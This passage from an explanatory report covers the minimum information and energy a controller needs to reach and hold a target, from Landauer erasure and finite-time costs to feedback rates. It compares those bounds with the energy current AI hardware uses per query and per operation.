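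In the first example, rain and dry weather are equally likely, and an agent succeeds if it goes out with an umbrella in the rain or without one when it is dry. Staying at home counts as failure. If the agent succeeds 99% of the time, its outcome has 0.08 bits of entropy, which is 0.92 bits less than the initial one bit of uncertainty about the weather. But an agent that always stays at home fails every time, so its outcome has zero entropy, a reduction of one full bit. The original theorem therefore can't show that the successful agent knows anything about the weather.

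In the new version, the best blind policy is to toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella. It succeeds half the time in either weather, so its loss is 1 bit. (Always taking the umbrella would also succeed half the time overall, but it would never succeed in dry weather, so the relative entropy would be infinite.) An agent that always succeeds must therefore use at least 1 bit of information about the weather, and 1 bit is enough. For an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, the correction weakens the result, but the theorem still shows that the agent isn't blind. A direct calculation gives a true minimum of 0.92 bits for that agent.

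In another example, an agent looks after a service that can fail in six ways, and has five possible repairs. Suppose that the faults are equally likely, that one repair fixes two of them, and that each of the other four repairs fixes one. An agent that always picks a working repair removes log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, of uncertainty. The original theorem requires comparing this with a blind agent that faces only five of the faults and always tries a repair that fixes only the sixth. The service then always stays broken, which removes log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of uncertainty. The theorem therefore shows only that the first agent needs at least 0.26 bits of information.

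Under the new theorem, the best blind agent tries the double repair a third of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. Its average loss is ⅓ log₂ 3 + ⅔ log₂ 6, or 2.25 bits. The successful agent must use at least that much information, and an agent that chooses the right repair every time uses exactly that much. In more complicated cases, the best blind policy can be hard to find by algebra, so the result comes with a procedure that starts with equal probabilities for every action and adjusts them step by step until they approach that policy.

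The same calculation works for the password. If the goal is for the million cells to hold a particular message, the best blind sender succeeds one time in 2⁵⁰, whatever the password is. The blind loss is 50 bits, so a sender who always succeeds must know at least 50 bits. The target is a million bits narrow compared with random contents but only 50 bits narrow compared with what a blind sender at the same lock would produce, and the information needed depends on the second comparison. In general, if the best blind policy hits a target one time in 2ⁿ from every starting state, a controller that always hits it must know at least n bits about the state.

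A goal distribution doesn't have to be narrow. In some poker situations, the best strategy is to raise, call and fold with specific probabilities, because opponents could exploit anything more predictable. Low entropy would be the wrong measure of success there, but players still have to know their cards to choose the right probabilities.

Other work extends the original theorem. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg broadened the analysis to general convex cost functions. The paper also applies information theory to reducing the drag of a turbulent flow along a wall. *Proof Explained* lists controllers that must remember earlier states among the cases still to be worked out.

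### From bits to joules

None of these theorems involves energy. Touchette and Lloyd stress that theirs doesn't depend on thermodynamics or any other physical principle, so it applies to the strings in a guessing game as well as to a gas. They treat heat separately by considering a system in contact with a heat bath, and they derive a limit like Sagawa and Ueda's on how much heat a controller can turn into work. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes a similar limit on physical entropy for controllers that act repeatedly. These limits apply to what a controller can gain by using information, but the controller must expend energy when it resets its memory.

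The controller needs a record of about 10 bits to position the carriage on the rail, and clearing that record takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at 300 K. A controller that positions a thousand carriages with a single 10-bit memory has to clear the memory for each new measurement, which takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules in all.

Knowledge of the rules takes fewer resources to keep using because the controller doesn't have to clear it between uses. A controller that has learned how a lock works can apply the same 140 bits to every lock of that kind, though it has to measure the state afresh each time.

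The blind baseline can also require energy, but something other than the controller may supply it. For the million memory cells, the lock's power supply provides that energy. For the carriage, the baseline is zero, so the whole physical minimum is the energy needed to clear the controller's record. Halving the target's width adds one bit to the record and 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules to the minimum energy needed to clear it, regardless of the carriage's mass.

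## What do speed, accuracy and lasting stability add to the cost?

The minimum energy for positioning the carriage assumes unlimited time and leaves out the energy needed to keep the carriage in place afterwards. A deadline adds dissipation. Without a deadline, making misses rarer takes very little extra energy, although a process with finite speeds can't eliminate them. Keeping a system on target can take no energy or a steady supply of power, depending on what holds it there.

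### Accuracy without a deadline

An imperfect reset removes less entropy than a perfect one, so it can take less work. Suppose a reset leaves a random bit in the wrong state with probability ε. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Optimal finite-time bit erasure under full control*, give the least average work as

W ≥ kT [ln 2 − h(ε)],

where h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε) is the entropy that remains in the bit. The minimum is 0.368 kT for an error rate of one in ten, 0.637 kT for one in a hundred and 0.685 kT for one in a thousand. A perfect reset takes 0.693 kT, so eliminating the last one-in-a-thousand errors adds only 0.008 kT.

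The minimum work for a reset therefore levels off as misses become rarer, although it grows without limit as the target narrows. Setting the dial with a million positions to zero from a random position takes at least 13.8 kT if the procedure has to work every time, and at least 13.6 kT if it may fail one time in a hundred.

### Working to a deadline

The extra dissipation from working quickly is easiest to calculate for an overdamped particle, which stops almost as soon as the force on it stops. A bead in water behaves like this. To move the bead a distance Δx in time τ, the controller has to push it at a speed of Δx/τ against a drag force of γΔx/τ, where γ is the friction coefficient. Multiplying by the distance gives the work done against drag, γ(Δx)²/τ. The diffusion constant D, which measures how fast the bead wanders at random, equals kT/γ, so this work is

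kT (Δx)²/(Dτ),

and all of it becomes heat.

A reset has to move a whole probability distribution, and different parts of it may move different distances. Picture the starting distribution as a heap of sand that someone has to rearrange into a heap of another shape. Every plan for moving the sand has an average squared distance, and the smallest such average is 𝒲², the square of the *Wasserstein distance* between the two distributions. As Tojo, Nagase and colleagues (2025) explain in *Optimizing optimal transport*, the dissipation is at least

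kT 𝒲²/(Dτ),

and a controller that can shape the forces freely can reach this minimum. Halving the time doubles the dissipation, and doubling the distance quadruples it.

In a companion paper, *Finite-time Landauer principle* (2020), Proesmans and colleagues apply this to a particle in one of two wells. If V is the variance of its position before the reset, the least work for a perfect reset lies between

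kT [ln 2 + V/(2Dτ)] and kT [ln 2 + 2V/(Dτ)].

The two limits correspond to different ways of resetting the bit. A slow reset leaves the particle settled in the left well, so a particle that starts on the right has to travel the full distance between the wells. A very fast reset pushes that particle just past the midpoint and puts up a barrier behind it. The bit then counts as reset, and the particle slides to the bottom of the well by itself. The controller has moved it half as far, which causes a quarter of the dissipation.

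For a bead two micrometres across in water, D is about 0.25 square micrometres per second. If the wells are a micrometre apart, V is about 0.25 square micrometres. Resetting the bead then requires about 0.71 kT in 100 seconds, between 1.2 and 2.7 kT in one second, and about 500 kT in a millisecond. Almost all of the 500 kT is due to the short time limit.

These figures depend heavily on the size of the memory. If the bead and the distance between the wells both shrink by a factor of 100, V falls by a factor of 10,000 and D rises by a factor of 100. The smaller memory can then reset a million times faster with the same dissipation. So the energy needed to reset at a given speed varies between devices, and an engineer can get a faster reset by using a smaller device with less friction instead of more energy.

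Proesmans and colleagues also compared their minimum with earlier experiments. For slow resets, the work above kT ln 2 was 5.7 times the least possible excess in Bérut's group's experiment and 3.1 times in Jun's group's. But experimenters can only approximate the ideal procedure, because it requires sudden jumps in the forces and an exact model of the system.

*Fast-erasure energy-cost lower bound and its first-order correction under restricted control* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the least dissipation possible when the controller can only tilt the wells and change their overall curvature. For a fast, nearly perfect reset, this minimum is twice as high as with full control. These forces can't move the right half of the distribution without also moving the left half. Even so, the dissipation stays finite as the success rate approaches 100%.

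In *Minimally dissipative multi-bit logical operations*, Klinger and Rotskoff (2025) extend the analysis to logic gates with two input bits. They prove that requiring a gate to be faster or more accurate never lowers the minimum work. They also show that resetting two independent bits together saves no work compared with resetting them separately.

### Narrower targets and deadlines

Tojo and colleagues' main addition is to choose the best final distribution as well as the best route to it. A task usually specifies only part of the final distribution, such as its average position or its spread, and many distributions satisfy the same requirement. If the task is to reduce a particle's typical spread from σ₁ to σ₂ without moving its average position, the cheapest method shrinks the whole distribution in proportion. In one dimension, the least dissipation is then

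kT (σ₁ − σ₂)²/(Dτ).

Shrinking the spread to a tenth of its starting value dissipates 0.81 kT σ₁²/(Dτ), and shrinking it to a hundredth dissipates 0.98 kT σ₁²/(Dτ). The dissipation cannot exceed kT σ₁²/(Dτ), because no part of the distribution has to travel further than the centre. Once the target is narrow, narrowing it further therefore adds almost nothing to the dissipation needed to meet the deadline, although the stored free energy still rises by about kT ln 2 each time the spread halves.

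Fast measurement follows a similar pattern. In an example from Tojo and colleagues, the position of a memory particle becomes correlated with that of another particle. The minimum dissipation is proportional to 1 − e^(−2I), where I is the mutual information in natural units. It reaches 75% of its upper limit for one bit and 94% for two.

All these formulas assume no limit on how strong the controller's forces can be or how sharply they can vary. Real equipment has such limits, and they matter most when the task allows no errors.

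### Why perfect accuracy is out of reach

Van Vu and Saito (2025), in *Time-Cost-Error Trade-Off Relation in Thermodynamics*, study systems that jump between a fixed set of states, some wanted and the rest unwanted. Let P be the total probability of the unwanted states. Van Vu and Saito define the error as 1/ln(1/P), which reaches zero only when P does, and prove that

time × cost × final error ≥ 1 − (final error)/(initial error).

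Their "cost" is a rate, not an amount of energy. It is

C = ω Φ(s).

Here ω is the highest rate at which any unwanted state empties into the wanted ones during the process, s is the average entropy produced per jump between the two groups, and Φ is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as s increases. If the process produces no entropy, as many jumps go back to the unwanted states as leave them, and the error doesn't shrink. Producing 0.23k per jump gives Φ = 0.5, and 1.9k gives Φ = 0.9. Beyond that, producing more entropy hardly helps, since C can't exceed ω.

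The trade-off is easier to read when rewritten as

P_final ≥ P_initial e^(−Cτ).

At best, the unwanted states lose a fixed fraction of their remaining probability in each moment, so eliminating it entirely would take unlimited time or unlimited jump rates. For a random bit whose jump rate is at most 1,000 per second, reaching an error rate of one in a million takes at least 13 milliseconds, and one in a trillion takes at least 27. Near-perfect accuracy is achievable because each tenfold reduction in error adds only 2.3 milliseconds to the minimum time.

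This seems to contradict Proesmans and colleagues, who give a finite amount of work for a perfect reset in finite time. The results differ because Proesmans and colleagues let an ideal controller use infinitely sharp forces, while Van Vu and Saito assume finite jump rates. Van Vu and Saito point out that a solid partition sweeping across a box can confine a particle to the left half with certainty. Their theorem excludes this case because the partition removes some of the states the particle could occupy. But a real partition is only a very high energy barrier, and a particle always has some chance of crossing it. *Optimal Finite-Time Thermodynamics of Effective Two-Level Systems* (2025) assumes that perfect erasure is impossible, and its sample resets have a target error of one in 100,000.

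### One quantum bit or many parts

A designer can also improve accuracy by building the bit from many parts. *Quantum vs Classical Erasure* (Neuser, Xuereb and colleagues, 2026) compares a single two-level quantum bit with an ordinary bit whose value is the majority vote of many small two-level parts. A magnetised region on a hard drive works like this, since its direction depends on a huge number of spins.

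With unlimited time and control, both kinds of bit have the same minimum heat, kT[ln 2 − h(ε)]. The ordinary bit reaches this minimum only if its probability is spread evenly over the microstates that count as 0 and evenly over those that count as 1. The two kinds differ much more when Neuser and colleagues restrict the equipment to a single control frequency and a limited number of steps.

In one model, each step swaps the state of a two-level system with that of a colder pair of levels, which a heat bath and a work source supply together. A quantum bit has to go through these swaps one after another. If the work source's two levels are equally populated, each swap at best halves the remaining error, so an error rate below one in a million takes at least 19 swaps. Halving the error with each swap would take unlimited dissipation. Performing all the swaps at once would save time but require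 a far more complicated interaction between many systems.

Because the ordinary bit can cool all its parts at the same time, adding parts makes it more reliable without making the reset longer. After one ideal swap under the same conditions, each part is correct 75% of the time, but the majority of 101 parts is wrong only about three times in a hundred million. The majority vote also reduces the effect of errors in the swap's timing, which directly spoil the state of a single quantum bit.

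Weak cooling is enough to reset a bit that has a large number of parts. In one of Neuser and colleagues' simulations, the ordinary bit has about 100 billion parts, and the energy gap in its heat bath is a million times smaller than the gap used for the quantum bit. The two bits dissipate similar amounts of heat, although the ordinary bit contains far more energy. A bit that contains less energy therefore doesn't necessarily dissipate less heat when it is reset. The simulations assume that the reset leaves the work sources and baths unchanged, so they don't measure the energy needed to run a laboratory.

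### Holding a target with a barrier

A system that has reached its target may drift away again. The protection that uses the least energy is an energy barrier, like the one between the two wells. Thermal motion carries a particle over a barrier of height B at a rate that falls roughly as e^(−B/kT). The hopping times of the bead in Lyon, 10 seconds with the low barrier and 50 minutes with the high one, roughly fit this formula.

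Each extra 2.3 kT of barrier height makes the hopping time about ten times longer. By this rule, a 25 kT barrier would keep the bead in place for about 2,000 years. That height is only 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The no-tilt control by Jun and colleagues showed that raising a barrier beside a particle takes almost no work. Once raised, the barrier needs no continuing power.

A billion such beads would still produce about a thousand errors a day. Raising the barriers by another 14 kT would reduce this to roughly one error in three years. The required barrier height grows only with the logarithm of the reliability, though no barrier makes errors impossible.

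### Holding a target with power

*Minimum energetic cost to maintain a target nonequilibrium state* (Horowitz, Zhou and England, 2017) compares two ways of holding a system in a state that it would otherwise leave. The first is to change the energies of the system's states so that the target becomes the new equilibrium. This takes free energy only once, and thermal motion then maintains the target. The second is to leave the energies unchanged and keep pushing the system back through extra transitions that consume energy. Living cells often do the second, using the chemical fuel ATP to run molecular chaperones, which keep proteins from misfolding and clumping together.

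The second method needs power for as long as it continues. The minimum power equals the rate at which the system would lose free energy if the pushing stopped. For a system with two states of equal energy that leaves either state at a rate r, keeping it in the target with an error rate of ε takes at least

kT r (1 − 2ε) ln[(1 − ε)/ε].

If the system leaves its target once a second on average, holding it there 99.9% of the time takes at least 6.9 kT per second, or 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ watts at 300 K. Cutting the time off target to one part in a million doubles that minimum. A controller reaches the minimum only if its own transitions are much faster than the system's natural ones, fast enough to be nearly reversible.

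After a year of this, the controller has used about 300 million times as much energy as resetting the bit once takes. But raising the barrier by 10 kT would reduce both r and the power by a factor of 22,000. *Information-theoretic bound on the entropy production to maintain a classical nonequilibrium distribution* (Horowitz and England, 2017) gives similar limits for several other control mechanisms. Each limit depends on how distinguishable the target distribution is from equilibrium.

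### Balancing something unstable

Some systems, such as a pencil balanced on its tip, move away from their target faster the further they are from it. Suppose the error in a system's position doubles every second, and the controller has measured the position only to within a certain interval. A second later, that interval has doubled too. One bit of new information can halve it again, so the controller needs at least one bit per second to keep the interval from growing. To reduce the error, it needs slightly more.

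The *data-rate theorem* generalises this. A linear system has several independent patterns of motion, or modes, and in each time step the error in a mode is multiplied by a factor λ. A mode is unstable if |λ| is greater than 1. To stabilise the whole system, the controller must receive information at a rate

R > Σ log₂|λ|,

where the sum runs over the unstable modes. If one mode doubles every second, a second quadruples and a third shrinks, the controller needs more than 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 bits per second. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits general versions of the theorem to Tatikonda and Mitter, and versions for noisy systems to Nair and Evans, among others.

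*Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback* (Martins and Dahleh, 2005) proves that a controller's corrections must carry at least log₂|λ| bits per step to keep an unstable system within bounds. If the system stays within bounds, the corrections must have cancelled the growth of the initial error. Anyone who knew all the corrections could therefore work out where the system started, with an accuracy that improves by a factor of |λ| at every step, and this takes log₂|λ| bits per step. The paper also shows that only the capacity above this threshold is available for suppressing outside disturbances.

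When the error doubles every second, the threshold is one bit per second. If the controller erases each bit at 300 K, this takes about 3 × 10⁻²¹ watts, or 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules in a year. The error of a 15-centimetre pencil doubles about every 0.07 seconds, so balancing it takes at least 14 bits per second and 4 × 10⁻²⁰ watts, while a pencil standing in a cup needs no information or power to stay up.

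The size of the permitted error doesn't appear in the theorem. Without outside disturbances, keeping the system within a millimetre takes the same number of bits per second as keeping it within a metre. The tighter limit requires about 10 more bits at the start, to locate the system a thousand times more precisely.

### Holding a target against noise

Thermal noise changes this because it keeps adding uncertainty. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit that covers noisy systems, including stable ones, for which the data-rate theorem gives no useful minimum. The controller must receive information at least as fast as the system's entropy would initially grow if control stopped.

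Consider a particle that diffuses freely while feedback keeps its typical distance from the target at σ. If the feedback stops, the variance of its position grows from σ² to σ² + 2Dt after a time t. For a bell curve, the entropy in natural units is half the logarithm of the variance plus a constant, so at first it grows at a rate of D/σ². This gives

information rate ≥ D/σ².

Halving the permitted distance therefore quadruples the information rate. To keep the two-micrometre bead within about 0.1 micrometres of its target, the controller needs at least 25 nats (36 bits) of information per second. If it has to erase this information at 300 K, it needs at least 10⁻¹⁹ watts. Keeping the bead within a nanometre takes 10,000 times as much power.

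This is the steepest increase in any of these minimums, but it applies only when feedback alone confines the particle. A spring that pulls the particle back at a relaxation rate r reduces the required information rate to D/σ² − r. If the spring is stiff enough to keep the particle within σ by itself, the required rate falls to zero. A one-off change to the energy landscape has then replaced continuous measurement, as in the first method of Horowitz and colleagues.

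Leighton and colleagues also apply their limit to a bit that flips at random. The minimum information rate multiplied by kT exactly equals the minimum power from the two-state formula above. Surprisingly, the controller that uses the least information sometimes flips a correct bit to the wrong value. For a bit that must be correct 99% of the time, it does this at about 1% of the natural flipping rate. A controller that never made this mistake would have to distinguish the two states more reliably than the task requires.

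Bacteria steer with far less information than this. Leighton and colleagues cite estimates of about 0.01 bits per second for bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient.

### The energy of continuous feedback

A feedback controller has to keep renewing its records. According to *Optimal feedback control under stepwise equilibration and partial observation* (2026), measuring and resetting therefore require energy of at least kT times the mutual information in every cycle.

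A controller that measures more often can need much more power. *An Informational Route to Negative Mobility* (2026) considers a controller that stores each reading in fresh memory and erases it before reusing that memory. If a reading has entropy h and the controller takes one every Δt seconds, erasure takes at least kT h/Δt of power. This minimum grows without limit as Δt approaches zero, even though the useful output stays finite.

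Much of this expense comes from throwing away old readings that are still informative. Ehrich, Still and Sivak (2022), in *Energetic cost of feedback control*, treat the controller as a physical object and work out the least energy for updating it. Let Z be the controller's state before the update, Z′ its state afterwards, and X the current state of the system. Apart from any energy that goes into the system itself, an update takes at least

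kT [H(Z|X) − H(Z′|X)],

where H(Z|X) is the entropy that Z still has for someone who knows X, in natural units. The more precisely the new state matches the system, the more energy the update needs. The better the old state already matched it, the less it needs. A controller that anticipates changes well has little to correct.

Suppose a controller checks a switch 1,000 times a second, and the switch flips at random about once every 100 seconds. If the controller stores and erases a fresh bit for every check, it needs at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ watts at 300 K. It can track the switch just as accurately by updating its old record instead, which has only a one in 100,000 chance of being out of date at any check. Ehrich and colleagues' formula then gives a minimum power of 5 × 10⁻²² watts, more than 5,000 times less.

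### Costs paid once and costs that recur

The table lists the minimums for reaching a target and for holding it. The last column gives the effect of halving the width of an already narrow target.

| Task | Physical minimum | How often | Halving the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the target slowly from equilibrium | kT ln(1/q) | Once | Adds kT ln 2 per dimension |
| Reaching it in time τ against drag | A further kT 𝒲²/(Dτ) | Once | Adds very little |
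| Holding it behind a high barrier | Almost zero | Only when an error needs repair | Depends on the shape of the well |
| Balancing an unstable system without noise | kT ln 2 × Σ log₂\|λ\| per time step | Continuously | No change after the start |
| Holding a freely diffusing particle by feedback | kT D/σ² per second | Continuously | Multiplies the power by four |

Energy that is needed only once per task still adds up if the task keeps changing. A memory that is reset a billion times a second uses energy for every reset, while a brick in a finished wall needs no more energy until something knocks it out of place.

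Whether a system needs continuing power to stay at a target depends less on how narrow the target is than on how the system is built. If a barrier, a spring or a cup can hold it there, the power can be close to zero. The system must keep using energy if it has to stay unstable, if disturbances are stronger than any available barrier, or if the target keeps moving.

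## How do the physical minimums compare with the energy machines use today?

For almost every target people care about, today's machines use far more energy than the physical minimum. Narrowing an outcome by a trillion bits takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ joules at 300 K, whether the energy goes into the system itself or into clearing a controller's record. That much energy would lift a one-milligram grain of sand by about 0.3 millimetres. A large AI model uses about 400 billion times this minimum to answer one question.

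### The energy of one question

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, simulated queries to three large open models running on busy servers. A typical answer had about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words). The median query used 0.31 watt-hours, or about 1,100 joules, and half of the queries used between 0.16 and 0.60 watt-hours. The median is close to the 0.24 watt-hours that Google measured for its Gemini app and the 0.34 that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave for ChatGPT. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

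Longer tasks use far more energy. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a 27-billion-parameter model on a server that handled one request at a time. It used 313 kilojoules per mathematics competition problem and about 3 megajoules per software bug it worked on. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, a heavy user of AI agents estimates that eight weeks of use, with 1,138 prompts, took roughly 70 to 330 kilowatt-hours, or 60 to 290 watt-hours per prompt.

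| Task | Energy (joules) | Random bits this energy could reset at the Landauer bound, at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing an outcome by a trillion bits, at the minimum | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 10¹² |
| Typical chatbot query | 1,100 | 4 × 10²³ |
| Long reasoning query | 14,000 | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Competition maths problem, one at a time | 313,000 | 10²⁶ |
| Software bug, one at a time | 3,000,000 | 10²⁷ |

The answers contain very little information by comparison. If a model chooses each token from a list of about 130,000, a 300-token answer has at most about 5,000 bits, and erasing a record of it takes at least 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules.

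### Ten million times the bound

*Thermodynamic bounds on energy use in Deep Neural Networks* (Tkachenko, 2025) compares the physical minimum with actual energy use for a single arithmetic operation. Recent chips use about 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules for an operation on 16-bit numbers. If the operation erases 16 random bits, the Landauer bound is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, so the chips use about ten million times the minimum.

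The newest hardware hasn't narrowed the gap much. NVIDIA lists a 100-megawatt data centre, built around its Vera Rubin chips, that performs 1.6 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations per second, which is 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation for the whole facility. With 4-bit numbers, which are accurate enough for much AI work, the figure falls to 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. But a 4-bit operation also has fewer bits to erase, so it still takes about four million times the bound. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, closing a ten-million-fold gap would take about 48 years.

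Tkachenko also gives figures in joules per token for two language models, one producing text and the other in training:

| Task | Today | Digital, at the Landauer bound | Analogue minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing text (Llama 65B) | 4 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁴ if fast, 0 if slow |
| Training (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |

These figures are rough. Llama 65B performs about 130 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. At 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation, that comes to 6 × 10⁻⁹ joules per token, about an eighth of the figure in the table.

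The gap also depends on which operations the minimum includes. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the energy use of current AI hardware at about 1.8 joules per token, or 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times the thermodynamic limit. This implies that the limit is the energy needed to erase only 6 to 60 bits per token, which would cover the token itself but none of the arithmetic that produces it. A minimum this low makes sense only if the machine can do the arithmetic without erasing anything.

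### Where the excess goes

Most of the excess arises inside the chip. Each time a logic gate switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance, including that of the wires attached to it, and an ordinary chip turns this energy into heat. *Photons = Tokens* puts the loss per switch at a thousand to a million times the Landauer bound. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) treats the switching energy as a more realistic minimum for conventional chips than the Landauer bound.

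For example, a gate and its wires with a capacitance of 10⁻¹⁶ farads, running at 0.7 volts, would dissipate about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per switching, or 8,500 times kT ln 2. One 16-bit operation uses as much energy as 20,000 of these switchings. That total includes the energy for the many steps of a multiplication and for the clock signal, which charges its own wires every cycle even when the data stay the same.

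Chips need some of this margin to prevent errors. Suppose a chip makes 10²⁰ switchings per second, and thermal noise can upset each one with probability e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy that protects it. Limiting errors to about one a year requires E to be about 63 kT, or 91 times kT ln 2. Protecting against thermal noise alone would therefore require a margin of about 100, well short of 8,500. Designers also have to allow for differences between billions of transistors and make them switch quickly.

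Moving data can use much more energy than doing arithmetic on it. To produce one token, the server that Luo and colleagues tested had to read all 27 billion parameters from memory, about 54 gigabytes. Each token used 29.8 joules when the server worked on one maths problem at a time. When it handled many conversations together, each reading of the parameters served several of them, and a token used 0.92 joules. The arithmetic per token was roughly the same in both cases, so at least 97% of the energy in the first case must have gone to something other than arithmetic, mainly memory traffic and hardware waiting for data.

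Cooling and power conversion account for little of the ten-million-fold gap. During the coding tasks, the graphics chips drew 56% of the server's power, the ordinary processors 24%, the fans about a tenth, and voltage conversion about 7%. The building also needs cooling, and Ostrovsky reports that less than half of the power in an AI data centre reaches the chips. If everything outside the chips used no power, the gap would shrink only by a factor of two or three.

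Acting on the physical world also takes energy to overcome friction and make materials. Placing a brick to within a millimetre, somewhere in a space 100 metres across, narrows its position by about 50 bits, which takes at least 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Lifting a 2.5-kilogram brick by one metre takes 25 joules, and firing the clay typically takes several million. Placing the brick ten times more precisely narrows its position by about 10 more bits, which raises the minimum by about a fifth but doesn't change the energy needed to fire the brick.

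### Slow analogue networks

The zero in Tkachenko's table comes from a neural network that computes by settling into equilibrium. A neural network computes the value of each artificial neuron by adding up the values of earlier neurons, multiplied by weights, and applying a fixed function f to the total. In an analogue machine, these values are physical quantities, such as voltages or displacements. Tkachenko describes a system with the energy

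E = Σ (κ_i/2) [x_i − f(Σ w_ji x_j + b_i)]²,

where x_i is the value of neuron i, w_ji is the weight from neuron j, b_i is a constant and κ_i is a stiffness. Each neuron behaves as if a spring were pulling it towards the value that the network's formula gives. When the input changes, the system settles into the new answer, where the energy is zero apart from thermal jitter.

This network's free energy is the same for every input. The least work needed equals the change in free energy, so the minimum for moving slowly from one input to the next is zero. The network has only one equilibrium for each input, so changing the input doesn't require merging two stable states, as resetting a digital memory does.

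The argument assumes a constant temperature, an input that changes much more slowly than any part of the network settles, and components that can be built with exactly these interactions. It leaves out the energy needed to clear the record of the answer. In a faster analogue design, signals pass through the layers in one direction and each neuron has to switch off after use. That reset has a Landauer minimum, which gives the 10⁻¹⁴ joules per token in the table.

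Training has a minimum even when it is slow. Tkachenko's network learns by holding its inputs and outputs at the values in each training example while the weights drift to relieve the strain. Different examples pull the weights in different directions, which makes the drift noisy. Thermal motion adds more noise, and learning suffers once the thermal noise is as large as the noise from the examples. The pulls must therefore be strong enough to stand out, and strong pulls dissipate energy as the weights move. For N parameters and D training examples, the result is

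E_train ≳ 2NDkT.

This estimate applies to networks that learn in this way and isn't a minimum for learning in general. It assumes that the examples are independent and that their pulls vary about as much as they agree. DeepSeek-V3 learned from about 14.8 trillion tokens, so its analogue minimum would be about 74,000 joules, the energy used by fewer than 70 typical chatbot queries. At 0.2 joules per token, the actual training used about 3 × 10¹² joules, or 820 megawatt-hours.

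### Reversible computing

Digital computers can also, in principle, avoid the Landauer bound by never erasing anything. In Bennett's 1973 scheme, the computer finishes a calculation, copies the answer and then runs the calculation backwards to return its working memory to its original state. Works in Progress compares this to a hiker retracing their steps. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, notes that reversible logic gates have no fundamental minimum dissipation.

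To save energy in practice, a reversible chip also has to raise and lower its voltages gradually, so that most of the charge flows back into the power supply. According to *RENESIS* (2026), the energy lost per operation is roughly proportional to speed, so running at half the speed about halves the loss. The circuits also need extra wires, and extra steps to undo intermediate results.

As a student in the 1990s, Michael Frank switched from AI to the physical limits of computing after realising how much energy AI would use (Quanta Magazine, 2025). He now works at Vaire Computing, a London company that tested a reversible chip called Ice River in August 2025. The chip used around 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Ordinary AI hardware improves by about as much in a year.

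DeBenedictis counts about a dozen programmes that have made test chips of this general kind, none of which scaled up to a commercial product. He blames the inductors, which store the returned energy between cycles but lose too much of it. He proposes superconducting inductors, and calculates that a small chip that controls a quantum computer would need only a single layer of them, while a high-end AI chip would need hundreds.

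Single memory devices have come much closer to the Landauer bound. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) pushed a magnetic vortex back and forth between two positions in a superconductor at 4.2 K, using as little work as four times the bound per cycle. This motion doesn't reset the bit, so they simulated a reset and found it would take less than ten times the bound.

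Running cold doesn't improve the device's efficiency relative to the bound. The bound is 71 times lower at 4.2 K than at 300 K, but Tkachenko shows that even an ideal refrigerator multiplies the total energy by 71 when it moves the heat into a warm room. Real refrigerators need considerably more. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, likewise notes that refrigeration considerably shrinks the device's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

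### The cost of finding a plan

A controller may also have to work out how to reach its target, which takes energy beyond that needed to carry out the plan. Suppose a computer can find a 60-bit password only by trying one guess after another, and can check each guess itself. A reversible computer can test a guess, undo the test and move on to the next, so the wrong guesses leave nothing to erase. Only the password remains at the end, and erasing it takes at least 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, however many guesses the computer made. If there is no deadline, no physical law sets a minimum energy for each step of the search.

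On an ordinary computer, every wrong guess uses energy. The search takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ guesses on average. If each guess needs a thousand operations at 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules each, the total is 80 kilowatt-hours. A 70-bit password would take about a thousand times as much, or 82 megawatt-hours, though the physical minimum would rise by only 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. So a search's energy use can grow exponentially with the target's narrowness, while the physical minimum grows linearly.

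Guessing blindly is the worst case. If a lock clicks after each correct digit, the number of guesses grows only in proportion to the number of digits. Most practical problems provide at least some feedback like this.

*The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* gives the minimum energy for one step of a planner that predicts future states. If the planner overwrites its current predicted state with the next one, the minimum is kT ln 2 for each bit of the old state that can't be recovered from the new one. If the planner could always recover the old state in full, the minimum would be zero. The paper doesn't give a figure because the minimum depends on the planner's model.

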